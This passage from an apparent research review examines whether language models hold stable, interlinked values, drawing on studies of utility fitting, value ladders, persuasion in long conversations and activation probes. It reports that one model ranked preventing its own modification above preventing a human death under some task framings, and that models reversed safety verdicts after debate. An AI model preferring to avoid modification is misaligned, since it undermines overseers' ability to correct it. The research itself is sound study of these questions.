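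In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared the values behind a model's brief decisions with those in its extended arguments. They mainly used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman with a terminal illness should announce it on social media. For the brief decisions, they treated each dilemma as a match between two teams of values and updated the score of every value on both sides, using a method designed to rank players of online games. For the extended arguments, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of preference and recorded how early each value appeared.

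The two sets of preferences barely matched. For answers with ten arguments, the correlations were about 0.2 at best across five families of small models, each tested before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. That training usually raised the correlations slightly. A limited check on models of around 70 billion parameters found even lower correlations, so using a larger model doesn't seem to fix the mismatch.

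Some of this mismatch is probably measurement noise. When Nair and Wang had the same model write its long answers ten times, the rankings agreed only modestly, with average correlations of no more than about 0.4. Rankings that vary this much between runs cannot closely match those from any other measure. The order of arguments may also follow essay conventions, where the case in favour commonly comes first.

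### Changes of task and instruction

Larger and newer models answer more consistently when the wording changes slightly, but their answers still vary with what the user wants them for. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, gifts of money and the shutdown of the AI system. Each choice appeared either as a bare question or as part of a task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

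The overall ranking stayed similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, which is unsurprising for a list that runs from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was the video script, and for none in the other tasks. In a companion experiment on how models rank countries, changing the task shifted Llama 3.3 70B's choices significantly in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the temperature.

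Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they deliberately tried to change the value rankings of eight models from three families. They used six methods: direct instruction, scoring rubrics, worked examples, scenarios, persuasion and assigned personas. The larger models' rankings moved much more than the smaller ones', and scenarios worked best.

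Here, instability grew as models improved, whereas we would expect it to shrink if it arose because models had nothing definite to express. The natural explanation is that more capable models respond more to their prompts, as their developers train them to do. This counts against the idea that the shifts are random, but it doesn't show what in the models the prompts affect.

Tang and colleagues also found that some values, such as privacy and respect, rose and fell together. These correlations were more alike in large models from different families than in small models from the same family. Shared human text could produce this similarity, and so could a shared understanding of how privacy matters to respect. Separate corrections by different companies would not obviously do so. Privacy is more likely to be an instance of respect than a means to it, because reading someone's letters is itself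 a way of disrespecting them.

A stricter test of consistency uses outcomes that differ only in degree. *Incoherent Values?*, a 2026 preprint, built "ladders" of seven outcomes that improve step by step, for example from a flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life. Models ranked two outcomes from the same ladder correctly 97.3% of the time. They were less consistent when comparing each outcome with one fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator from death. A consistent model would never choose a better outcome over the alternative less often than a worse one, but models met this condition for only 59.5% of ladders on average. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80.1% in its better configuration, and GPT-5.4 reached 58.6%.

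Noise can easily make a ladder fail this criterion. Suppose the true chance of choosing the ladder option rises from 50% to 55% between two rungs. With 20 trials per rung, as in the alligator example, the observed rate would fall about one time in three by luck, and a ladder has six steps. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figure. GLM-4.5 met the criterion for 10.1% of ladders before assistant training and for over 70% afterwards. The preprint takes this as support for the idea that assistant training selects among a model's many characters.

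### Long conversations

All these comparisons start from a fresh conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, examined what happens to a model's positions as a conversation grows. The beliefs they studied are mostly verdicts on moral, safety and political questions, so these are closer to values than to beliefs about the world. The researchers recorded a model's verdicts on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. The model then either debated another model for ten rounds or read that model's attempts to persuade it, and the researchers asked for its verdicts again. They also tested behaviour by giving the model a task in which each available action implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism.

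| Model | Verdicts changed after debate (%) | Verdicts changed after persuasion with facts (%) | Actions changed after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 23.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 17.8 |

GPT-5 reversed more than half of its verdicts after ten rounds of debate. The researchers had picked safety requests on which two models disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower for less contested questions. GPT-5's agreement moved an average of 29 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its verdicts, while GPT-5 changed its verdicts more often than its actions. In longer conversations, verdicts shifted early and then settled, while actions kept changing.

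A model's stated values can change even when nobody argues with it. Geng and colleagues had six models read political books and other long texts before answering 51 survey questions, and Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers. When the models did their own web research instead, the changes were smaller, at 1.7% for GPT-5. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked Llama and Qwen models turn by turn and found that they often expressed a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, even when no instruction steered them. Tests that measure only the first reply may therefore overstate how strongly a model expresses a value later in the conversation.

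An assigned role can make values more stable. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), models played people with value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, through repeated conversations. Only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters changed position by the strict measure. That measure tends to understate change because it compares the first two conversations with the whole history, including those two. Earlier models were less stable. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) reports that in some of them, a change of topic altered a character's values more than years of growing up alter a young person's.

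### Lost values or changed inputs

These results could mean that models have no lasting values and produce whatever judgment fits each prompt, or that they have lasting values and the prompt changed the inputs. A debate may have altered GPT-5's beliefs about the consequences of an action, in which case a network of linked beliefs should produce a new verdict. The prompt may also have assigned a role. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among others, found that mentioning a country often shifted answers to survey questions substantially. If a model is asked to answer as a Nigerian or a Swede, such a shift is little evidence that its own values are inconsistent.

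The shifts follow a pattern. In Trhlik and colleagues' study, all five models' country rankings shifted towards poorer regions when the models wrote a video script and towards richer ones when they answered the bare question. This rules out pure noise, but the models could still hold separate preferences. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their predictions of what the user expected.

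One experiment comes close to testing whether reasons drive the change. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences in each political text that were most relevant to a survey question. If the model had been responding to reasons, it should have shifted less. Grok 4 shifted on 90% of questions after reading the full conservative texts, on 86.7% without the ten most relevant sentences, and on 90% without the top 200. The researchers conclude that the general framing caused most of the shift. But when Grok 4 read only the ten most relevant sentences, it still shifted on 76.7% of questions, and with only the top 50 it shifted on 90%. Either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was therefore nearly enough to produce the full effect. The experiment also selected sentences by how similar their meaning was to the topic, so it may have missed some reasons. For example, a sentence about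 fish may give a reason for banning plastics.

Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, looked instead at how far a change in one belief spreads to others. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B played 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American survey, and another copy tried to make each character more extreme about a belief it cared about. Over 30 turns, the researchers tracked how important this target belief was to the character and how much money and time it would give to it, among other measures. They also asked about a related belief and an unimportant one. Scores for the related belief rose along with those for the target, while scores for the unimportant one stayed comparatively low and stable. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of interconnected beliefs.

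The result fits the network account, but the comparison was too easy. One target belief was that satisfying jobs matter greatly to well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. These are nearly the same claim, so similar wording could explain the spread. The unimportant beliefs used for comparison were about things like whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A fairer control would be a belief that matters just as much to the character but has nothing to do with work.

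To tell these readings apart, a study would have to measure means-end beliefs wherever it measures values. Suppose a model rates knowledge at 6 in a school essay and at 3 in a Reddit post. Using the earlier figures, with an intrinsic value of 2 and success worth 10, a network would produce the 3 if the model, when writing for Reddit, thought knowledge raised the chance of success from 0.3 to only 0.4. If it still put the chance at 0.7 with knowledge and still rated success at 10, its beliefs would not explain the drop. A role would be the more likely cause if the rating returned to 6 as soon as the role ended, and if other values the character was known for had shifted along with the rating. If repeated runs of the same prompt gave ratings between 3 and 6 that were unrelated to beliefs or role, the case for a lasting value would be weak.

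None of these studies measured whether the models' beliefs changed when their values did. Without that measurement, a defender of the network account can attribute any change in values to an unobserved change in beliefs, so no result could contradict the account. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training a model to keep its beliefs consistent would also make its values more consistent, but they did not test this. Questions about belief would be easy to add, since Smolin and Wilder found that a capable model's stated probability is a good guide to its belief.

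## Whether models value means for the sake of their ends

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether a language model values one outcome because it leads to another. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred from the choices how much each model valued each outcome. They then checked whether the values of means followed from the values of ends. The choices were orderly, especially in more capable models, but the evidence on means and ends is much more limited.

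### From choices to utilities

The researchers used 500 short outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave the model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and told it to answer with one letter. They asked each question 20 times, 10 times in each order, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o, for example, picked A in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000, and always chose the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders records a consistent choice of A as a 50–50 split, which is a reasonable way to represent indifference.

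Because answers vary, the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number. The mean, *μ*, is how much the model values the outcome, and the variance, *σ²*, is how much that value wavers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

$$\Pr(\text{model picks } x) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *Φ* converts the fraction *z* into a probability, giving 0.5 when the two means are equal. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until these predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. With 500 outcomes, there are 1,000 numbers to fit. The researchers used about 9,000 of the nearly 125,000 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs where the choice was close and on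 outcomes they had rarely compared.

The fitted utilities predicted which option GPT-4o would favour in 92% of comparisons not used in the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a fake model that chose at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

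Like any utility function, the fitted utilities don't include beliefs, so they would fit 500 separately learned judgments as well as a network of linked beliefs if both were equally consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities are more alike in more capable models, and they suggest that overlapping training data causes this. Models could learn a widely shared human ranking from that data without learning the reasons behind it.

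Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge one limitation that does involve beliefs. A model that thinks researchers have already cured cancer may place a low value on the news that cancer has been cured. De Font-Reaulx makes the same point about vaccinating someone who is already immune. Mazeika and colleagues report little distortion of this kind in practice.

The researchers also offered the models gambles. A consistent model should value a 50% chance of $100 halfway between its values for getting $100 and getting nothing. More capable models came closer to this. The correlation between MMLU score and the size of the error was −0.87, or −0.68 when the prompt described an uncertain event without giving probabilities. In one such case, the value of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average value of particular candidates winning, weighted by their chances.

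This is some evidence that beliefs affect values, since the prompt did not supply the weights. But a model that generally likes Democrats might rate the party's victory and each candidate's victory about equally without using any weights. A candidate's victory is also one way for the party to win, so this is not a link between a means and an end.

### The test of means and ends

To test such links directly, the researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two end states, and a chance of getting from each start to each end. In their example, Bob either works hard to get a promotion or doesn't. If he works hard, he has a 70% chance of a promotion with a higher salary and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

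Suppose a model values the promotion at 10 and burning out at 0. If it values Bob's effort only for what it leads to, working hard is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and not working hard is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. The gap of 5 matches de Font-Reaulx's formula, which multiplies the difference in value (10) by the difference in probability (0.5). For each scenario, the researchers chose the two end values that made all four numbers, the end values and the two action values calculated from them, fit the model's utilities as closely as possible. They called the remaining mismatch the *instrumentality loss*. A model with utilities of 7, 2, 10 and 0 would have a loss of zero.

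The loss fell as models became more capable (correlation with MMLU score: −0.56). The researchers then replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that working hard made promotion less likely. The loss stayed high and no longer fell with capability (correlation: 0.13). They conclude that the models' values are based on causal links between outcomes in some cases.

The correlation of −0.56 is moderate, with MMLU scores accounting for about 31% of the variation in loss. On the published charts, losses range from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 when the chances are realistic and from roughly 0.15 to 0.5 when they are unrealistic, so the contrast must come mainly from the more capable models.

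A more basic problem is that a model with no links between its values could get the same result. Suppose a model learned from ordinary text that hard work is good, slacking is fairly bad, promotions are excellent and burnout is terrible, and rates them 8, 3, 10 and 0. The table shows the ordinary least squares fit to these ratings with the realistic chances and with the chances of promotion swapped.

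| State | Separately learned rating | Closest fit, realistic chances | Closest fit, swapped chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob works hard | 8 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| Bob does not work hard | 3 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Bob gets the promotion | 10 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Bob burns out and leaves | 0 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Each number is off by only about half a point with realistic chances, but the two starting states are off by around four points when the chances are swapped. This model would therefore have a low loss in the main test and a high loss in the control, even though none of its ratings depends on another. People tend to praise things that lead to good results, so a model that learns their praise item by item will often give ratings that look instrumental.

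The control's meaning depends on whether the prompts included the chances, which Mazeika and colleagues don't specify. If the models never saw them, swapping the chances changed only the researchers' calculation. The control would then show that the method cannot fit just any set of utilities, but not what happens when a model's beliefs change.

If the models were shown the chances, the result counts against the network account. If a model accepted that hard work made promotion less likely, and valued hard work only as a means to promotion, it should have rated working hard at 2 and not working hard at 7. These ratings would fit the swapped chances perfectly, so the loss would have stayed low. A high loss would mean either that the models didn't accept the stated chances or that they accepted them without revising their values.

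The test can also miss real dependence, because it gives intrinsic value only to the end states. A model might dislike working hard in itself but still value it as a route to promotion. If that dislike is worth −2, the model would rate working hard at 5 instead of 7, and the test would count the difference as a failure in its loss.

The prompt's wording also blurs the line between signs and causes. It presents the options as observations and includes the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", which encourages the model to infer what else is likely to be true. A model could rate Bob's hard work highly as a sign of a promotion, even if it didn't believe the work leads to one. The description of the outcome also includes its purpose, since Bob works hard "to get a promotion", so a model can find the connection just by reading the sentence.

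In a separate experiment, Mazeika and colleagues changed the values of Llama 3.1 8B by training it to match the choices that simulated panels of American citizens made between outcomes. On questions left out of the training, its agreement with the panel majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model could have improved without values spreading through a network, because the researchers held back questions, not outcomes. The 10,196 training questions covered 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared about 55 times on average. The model could have learned a new value for each outcome separately, then compared those values when given an unfamiliar pair.

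### The objection from value ladders

The preprint *Incoherent Values?* challenges the claim that models' preferences are coherent, though it does not discuss the test of means and ends. It uses 100 ladders of better and worse outcomes, which start from items in Mazeika and colleagues' list. The researchers compared every outcome on each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, giving 3,000 series of choices per model. On average, models were consistent in only 59.5% of series. In the rest, they chose at least one outcome less often than a worse one.

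This is a form of preference cycle. A model may prefer great happiness to mild happiness in a direct comparison, yet choose mild happiness over saving an alligator and saving the alligator over great happiness. The researchers ran each comparison 20 times, but they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so random variation explains less of the inconsistency than the number of trials might suggest. Some of the inconsistency could come from how the researchers built the ladders. They kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order, but they concede that some neighbouring outcomes may still be too similar for a model to tell apart.

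The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most triples drawn from Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes involve large differences, as between a kayak and a fall in global poverty, so cycles should be rare. The ladders use small differences, where a slight fluctuation can reverse a choice. Even so, in the preprint, the closest consistent curve to each series accounted for 93% of the variation on average. The models therefore order outcomes fairly reliably when the differences are large, but not when they are small. Mazeika and colleagues' bell curves allow choices between similar outcomes to vary, but they don't allow the same two outcomes to switch places depending on the alternative.

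The preprint found no simple relation between coherence and model size. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without written reasoning. But the preprint's sample was much smaller than Mazeika and colleagues', and it compared only three sizes from one model family.

The preprint argues that the inconsistency reflects contradictions in the training data, because models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree, and best on life and species. But the comparison uses only one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species. Awkward wording in the religion ladder could be enough to produce its low score.

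The most useful finding for the question of means and ends is that models recognise which of two similar outcomes is better when they compare the two directly, but often don't carry that judgment over to comparisons with something else. The separate-preferences account predicts such conflicts between contexts, but they could also arise because spotting the stronger of two nearly identical sentences is easier than weighing happiness against an alligator's life. Either way, a researcher who expects a value to fall slightly after a change of belief should measure it against many alternatives, because a comparison with only one could hide the fall or show one that didn't happen.

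### Knowing a link and relying on it

An anthropologist may know that a village values a dance because the villagers believe it brings rain. She can predict that they would lose interest if they stopped believing this. Knowing this does not affect how much she values the dance herself, because she never believed it brought rain. A language model could similarly know many links between people's values and beliefs without any of them affecting its own values.

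Language models can predict which attitudes tend to go together in people. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, surveyed 376 American adults on 64 statements about politics, society and other subjects. They then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and asked it to predict the answer to another, covering every pair of statements and all five levels of agreement. The correlations between attitudes in GPT-4o's predictions closely followed those in the survey (the two sets correlated at 0.77).

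Similar wording explains little of this success. When Ma and Powell looked only at pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings, the figure was still 0.72. In one such pair, survey respondents who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns were bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. GPT-4o can evidently predict a good deal about which opinions people hold together, whether logic or political loyalty connects them.

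GPT-4o's correlations were also more extreme than the human ones, clustering near 1 and −1. Each came from only five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement, so the extreme values need not mean that GPT-4o overestimates how closely people's views are connected. If its predictions were 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 as that answer rose from 1 to 5, the correlation would be 0.89, even though the prediction hardly changed.

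Smaller models have some of the same ability. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues tested how well nine open models could predict whether users of a debating website would agree or disagree with a given position. Without information about a user, the models' average score was 50.5%, close to chance. It rose to 56.5% with the user's earlier opinions and to 56.0% with details such as age and religion. In one example, a model inferred from a user's doubts about God that the user would not think the universe needed a creator. This inference links one belief to another, as in a network, but the beliefs are the user's rather than the model's.

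A model could use the same kind of knowledge to answer the scenario about Bob. Most people in Bob's position would like a promotion and would see hard work as a way to get one. A model could score well on the test of means and ends by choosing the outcome that Bob would prefer, or that most people would prefer for him. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence that the fitted utilities also predict answers outside the forced choices. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This result doesn't connect the utilities to the beliefs that might explain them.

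To show that a model relies on a link, researchers need a version of the separating test. They could tell the model that Bob's company awards promotions by lottery, then ask how good it is that he works hard. A lower rating would show that the model can apply a belief it has just read, which is more than the existing test shows. But the model might only be interpreting the prompt sensibly, since the belief and the question appear together. A harder test is to establish the belief beforehand through training, as experiments that implant beliefs about rewards do, and then ask about the value without mentioning the link.

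### Whether a model's stated reasons cause its judgments

If asked why hard work is good, a model may reply that it leads to promotion. The reply states a means-end belief, but the model may not have judged hard work good for that reason. When the explanation comes after the judgment, it can't have caused the judgment, because a model writes its text in order. The explanation might still describe a link that did shape the judgment, or it might be a plausible justification that the model could write for anyone's opinion.

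Such explanations may be unreliable. Nair and Wang compared the values behind models' brief decisions with the values that came first in the models' longer arguments, and the two barely matched. Their method ranks values and does not test causes, so the poor match doesn't rule out that particular reasons affected the decisions. But it suggests that a model's arguments are an unreliable guide to why it makes its choices.

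A model can use reasons it writes before an answer to produce that answer, unlike reasons it writes afterward. *Incoherent Values?* tested six models with and without written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of ladder series in which each model was consistent.

| Model | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
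| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning changed many of the models' value judgments and usually made them more consistent, most of all in the GPT-5.4 family. But the reasoning setting also changed the prompt and gave the models more computation before they answered. The extra computation could have caused the improvement, regardless of the content of the reasoning.

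The preprint suggests that reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating new ones. Its evidence is that GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 56% to 90% on life and species but only from 7% to 10% on religion, the subject with the single ladder. The comparison between models is evidence against this, since the least consistent model, GPT-5.4 Nano, improved the most.

Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case depended on the reasoning it had written, which is the strongest evidence that the content of reasoning matters. Those answers were probabilities, not value judgments, but the same design would work for values. A researcher could collect many pieces of reasoning about Bob and check whether those that connect effort to promotion lead to higher ratings of his effort.

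A more direct experiment would edit the model's reasoning. After the model wrote out its thoughts about Bob, the researcher would replace the sentence saying that hard work leads to promotion with one saying that it makes no difference to promotion. The model would then continue to a rating. For comparison, the researcher would instead change an equally positive sentence unrelated to promotion, such as one about Bob's pleasant office. If only the edit about promotion lowered the rating of hard work, and the rating of promotion stayed the same, the stated reason would have affected the judgment. The model might still be completing the argument on the page, as it would when imitating an author. To check, the researcher could present the edited argument as someone else's and ask the model for its own rating.

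## What probes show about how values are stored

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer, so researchers also look for values in its activations. The activations at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers look for a *direction* in this space along which texts about honesty, for example, lie further than other texts. They find it with a probe or by subtracting one set of average activations from another, as they do to produce a steering vector.

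If a probe detects honesty in a model's activations, the model represents honesty in some form, but it may not treat honesty as good. To predict the next word of a novel, a model has to recognise an honest character whether the narrator admires him or thinks him a fool.

### Closeness and dependence

The usual measure of how close two directions are is their *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(k, s) = \frac{k \cdot s}{\lVert k\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

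Cosine similarity is 1 if the directions for knowledge (*k*) and success (*s*) are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Like a correlation, it stays the same when *k* and *s* are swapped, so it can't show whether a model values knowledge for the sake of success or success for the sake of knowledge. A high similarity could also arise just because the model's training data praised both in the same kinds of text.

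One value can also depend on another when their directions are far apart. Part of the work in each layer falls to units called neurons. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, write the change that a layer's neurons make to the activations *x* in roughly this form:

$$\Delta x = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot r_i)\, w_i$$

Each neuron measures the activations along its input direction *r*, applies the function *σ* to the result, and adds its output direction *w* scaled by that amount. Suppose one neuron's *r* represented the value of success and its *w* represented the value of knowledge. Through that neuron, success would influence knowledge but knowledge would not influence success. This could happen even if the two directions were at right angles, so comparing the directions would not reveal the connection.

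### Recognising a value and holding it

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in models' activations that correspond to the five foundations of moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven models, each after pretraining (the first stage of learning to predict text) and again after assistant training. They used over 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation and, for comparison, 216 that broke only a social convention. They computed each foundation's direction by subtracting the average activations for the convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

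All five directions separated the labelled posts from the comparison posts in all seven pretrained models, though often only slightly. In the median pretrained model, a post labelled for authority scored higher than a comparison post about 61% of the time, and a post labelled for loyalty about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the labelled posts scored lower than the comparison posts at 33% of layers, and assistant training reduced this to 4%.

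Some of the foundations are also hard to tell apart. Yu and colleagues measured the gaps between foundations in units of the ordinary spread of scores. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 apart in all 14 models, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups fairness with care. The researchers suggest that some foundations are close because pretraining and assistant training both reward compliance. Assistant training can't be the whole explanation, because loyalty and authority were already close in the pretrained models. Human writing about armies, schools and families, where loyalty and obedience come up together, might be enough to explain it, as a common cause of how the models represent both values.

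Adding a direction to the activations changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with the amount added. The researchers also took the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction. For care, these included one feature that responds to physical suffering and another that responds to emotional distress. Adding the features worked at least as well as adding the whole direction in 17 of 20 cases. The directions therefore affect what a model says about morality. But physical suffering is something that care is about, so splitting care into features like these doesn't reveal any means of achieving care.

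A network of linked beliefs needs separate directions too, so finding them doesn't favour the separate-preferences account. Ngo suggested that many Westerners treat the other foundations as means to care. A model that did the same would still have to represent loyalty and harm separately to hold a belief about how one affects the other. The finding about pretraining does rule out the idea that developers' corrections create a model's moral categories one at a time. Corrections could still attach approval or disapproval, one at a time, to categories the model already has.

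A model might also have one direction for a value when discussing the value itself and another when dealing with a particular case. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested this with ten values, including patriotism, curiosity, courage and rest, in six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they used 800 sentences, half of them about the value and half not. A language model wrote a short interpretation of each sentence, and GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. The researchers trained probes to predict these scores from the activations, then applied the probes to descriptions of events and to the models' own analyses of situations that called for a decision.

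In all six models, the curiosity probe responded more to events involving curiosity than the other probes did, and the probes for other values showed the same pattern. This is evidence against an extreme separate-preferences account, in which every context has its own trigger and nothing connects them. Vocabulary explains some of the pattern, since stories about patriotism tend to mention soldiers and nations. The result for decisions is the weakest because the models were instructed to analyse each situation "only from the perspective of human-value", so many of the analyses probably named the value.

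The larger problem is that the probes measure how relevant a value is to a text. In one story, a critic writes a glowing review of a mediocre novel to get early access to future books. Qwen3 8B normally labeled the story unrelated to integrity. When Zhang and colleagues pushed its activations along the integrity direction, it labeled the story related, explaining that the critic's conduct could be seen as compromising integrity. The push made integrity more salient, but the answer gives no evidence that the model valued it more.

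The same method also shifted choices between two actions, which is closer to a test of value. For example, when a promise to a friend conflicted with an urgent meeting at work, adding more of the integrity direction made the model more likely to choose keeping the promise. But the researchers scored the choices by letter, and the letter does not always match the option the model writes out. In an example about a free dessert, Llama 3 8B answered "A" and then wrote out option B, which was to decline politely.

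Steering had no visible effect on how the models judged abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the abstract passages were clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, which left little room for steering to change the answer. The researchers had removed such clear-cut cases from the other two tests.

### Moral goodness in ratings of grammar and price

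People call a deed, a sentence or a watch "good" and easily distinguish the three senses. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models do too in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set had no added errors but included an object at one of four price levels, such as a watch worn by the nurse at the kidney donation. Models rated the first set for morality and grammar, and the second for morality and the object's value, on scales from −10 to 10.

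Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. In several models, morality affected both of the other ratings. Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, while people rated it at 8.22. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Price ratings with the model's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices |
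|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

The most capable models hardly showed the effect. Cho and colleagues suspect that it is still present inside them, because it appears in models from OpenAI and Google that only convert text into lists of numbers. This is weak evidence, because those are different models. The price comparison also lacks human ratings, and people might undervalue a clock in a fraudster's shop too.

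The researchers tested whether surprise or pleasantness could explain the results instead. Immoral sentences were not significantly more surprising to Qwen 2.5 7B than moral ones, and the link between morality and grammar remained after controlling for how surprising each sentence was. Pleasantness was harder to rule out. Across morally neutral scenes ranging from a warm spring day to a rotting rat, the average correlation between pleasantness and grammar was 0.18, compared with 0.37 for morality in the same 11 models. Pleasantness also had a significant effect on price in 8 of 19 models, so some of the apparent moral influence on price may be a reaction to anything unpleasant.

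This link between values is real but not reasoned, since no model plausibly believes that abandoning children causes bad grammar. Cho and colleagues trace it to the many uses of "good" in ordinary text, perhaps reinforced by later training that rewards different kinds of good answer in similar ways. The effect of reasoning supports this common-cause explanation. A link based on a belief about means and ends should usually survive reasoning, but when the models reasoned step by step before rating, the correlation with grammar stopped being significant in all 11 models that had shown it, and the correlation with price did so in 15 of 19.

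The influence ran in one direction. Morality distorted ratings of grammar and price, but neither of them distorted ratings of morality. A one-way effect is what the network account predicts for a means and its end, so it matters that one can arise here without any means-end belief. Cho and colleagues are not sure why it is one-way. A simple possibility is that the moral signal is stronger. Suppose the moral and grammatical directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and a sentence adds an amount *M* along the first and *G* along the second:

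$$\text{grammar score} = G + 0.3M, \qquad \text{moral score} = M + 0.3G$$

The overlap is the same both ways, but its effect depends on the range of each score. If *M* ranges from −10 to 10 and *G* only from −2 to 2, morality can shift the grammar score by up to 3 points, more than grammar itself can, while grammar can shift the moral score by only 0.6. A researcher who finds that success affects the value of knowledge more than the reverse would need to rule out such a difference in range before inferring that the model values knowledge as a means to success.

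Similarity can also change from layer to layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between sentences' scores on the moral and economic directions was 0.37 at an early layer and −0.80 at a middle layer. A researcher who checked only one of these layers could conclude either that the model links morality with wealth or that it treats them as opposites.

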